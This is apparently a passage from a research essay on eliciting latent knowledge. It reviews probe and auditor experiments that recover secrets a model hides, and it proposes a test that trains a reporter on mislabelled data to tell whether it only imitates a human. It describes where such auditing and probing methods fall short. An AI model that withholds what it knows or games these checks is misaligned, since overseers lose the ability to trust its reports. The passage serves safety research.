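People can check planted facts against an answer key, but ELK is meant for cases where nobody can check the answer. Mallen and colleagues moved closer to those cases by making the test questions harder than the training questions, and their best probe recovered somewhat less of the gap on the harder questions. Dietz and colleagues tested reviewers for a smaller model on kinds of fault left out of training. The reviewers' accuracy fell only from 93.9% to 90.6%, while a linear probe's fell from 88.2% to 81.0%. These drops are modest, but people can judge all of those answers, so the results can't be used to estimate the drop for answers that people can't judge.

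Cywiński and colleagues withheld the answer from the auditor, a less capable model than the one it was auditing. This imitates a developer's ignorance fairly well. But the secrets were a word, an instruction and the user's gender, all of which the auditor understood. By contrast, a predictor that has worked out how a thief will get past the camera may know something the developer would not recognise as an answer.

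A human simulator could also pass most of these tests, because researchers who hold the answer key are never wrong about the questions. To make the test harder for it, they could train a reporter on labels that contain a consistent human mistake, keep the correct answers to themselves, and check whether the reporter repeats the mistake or gives the correct answers. This test could show whether a method that looks inside the network avoids the mistake, at least for mistakes someone already knows how to correct.
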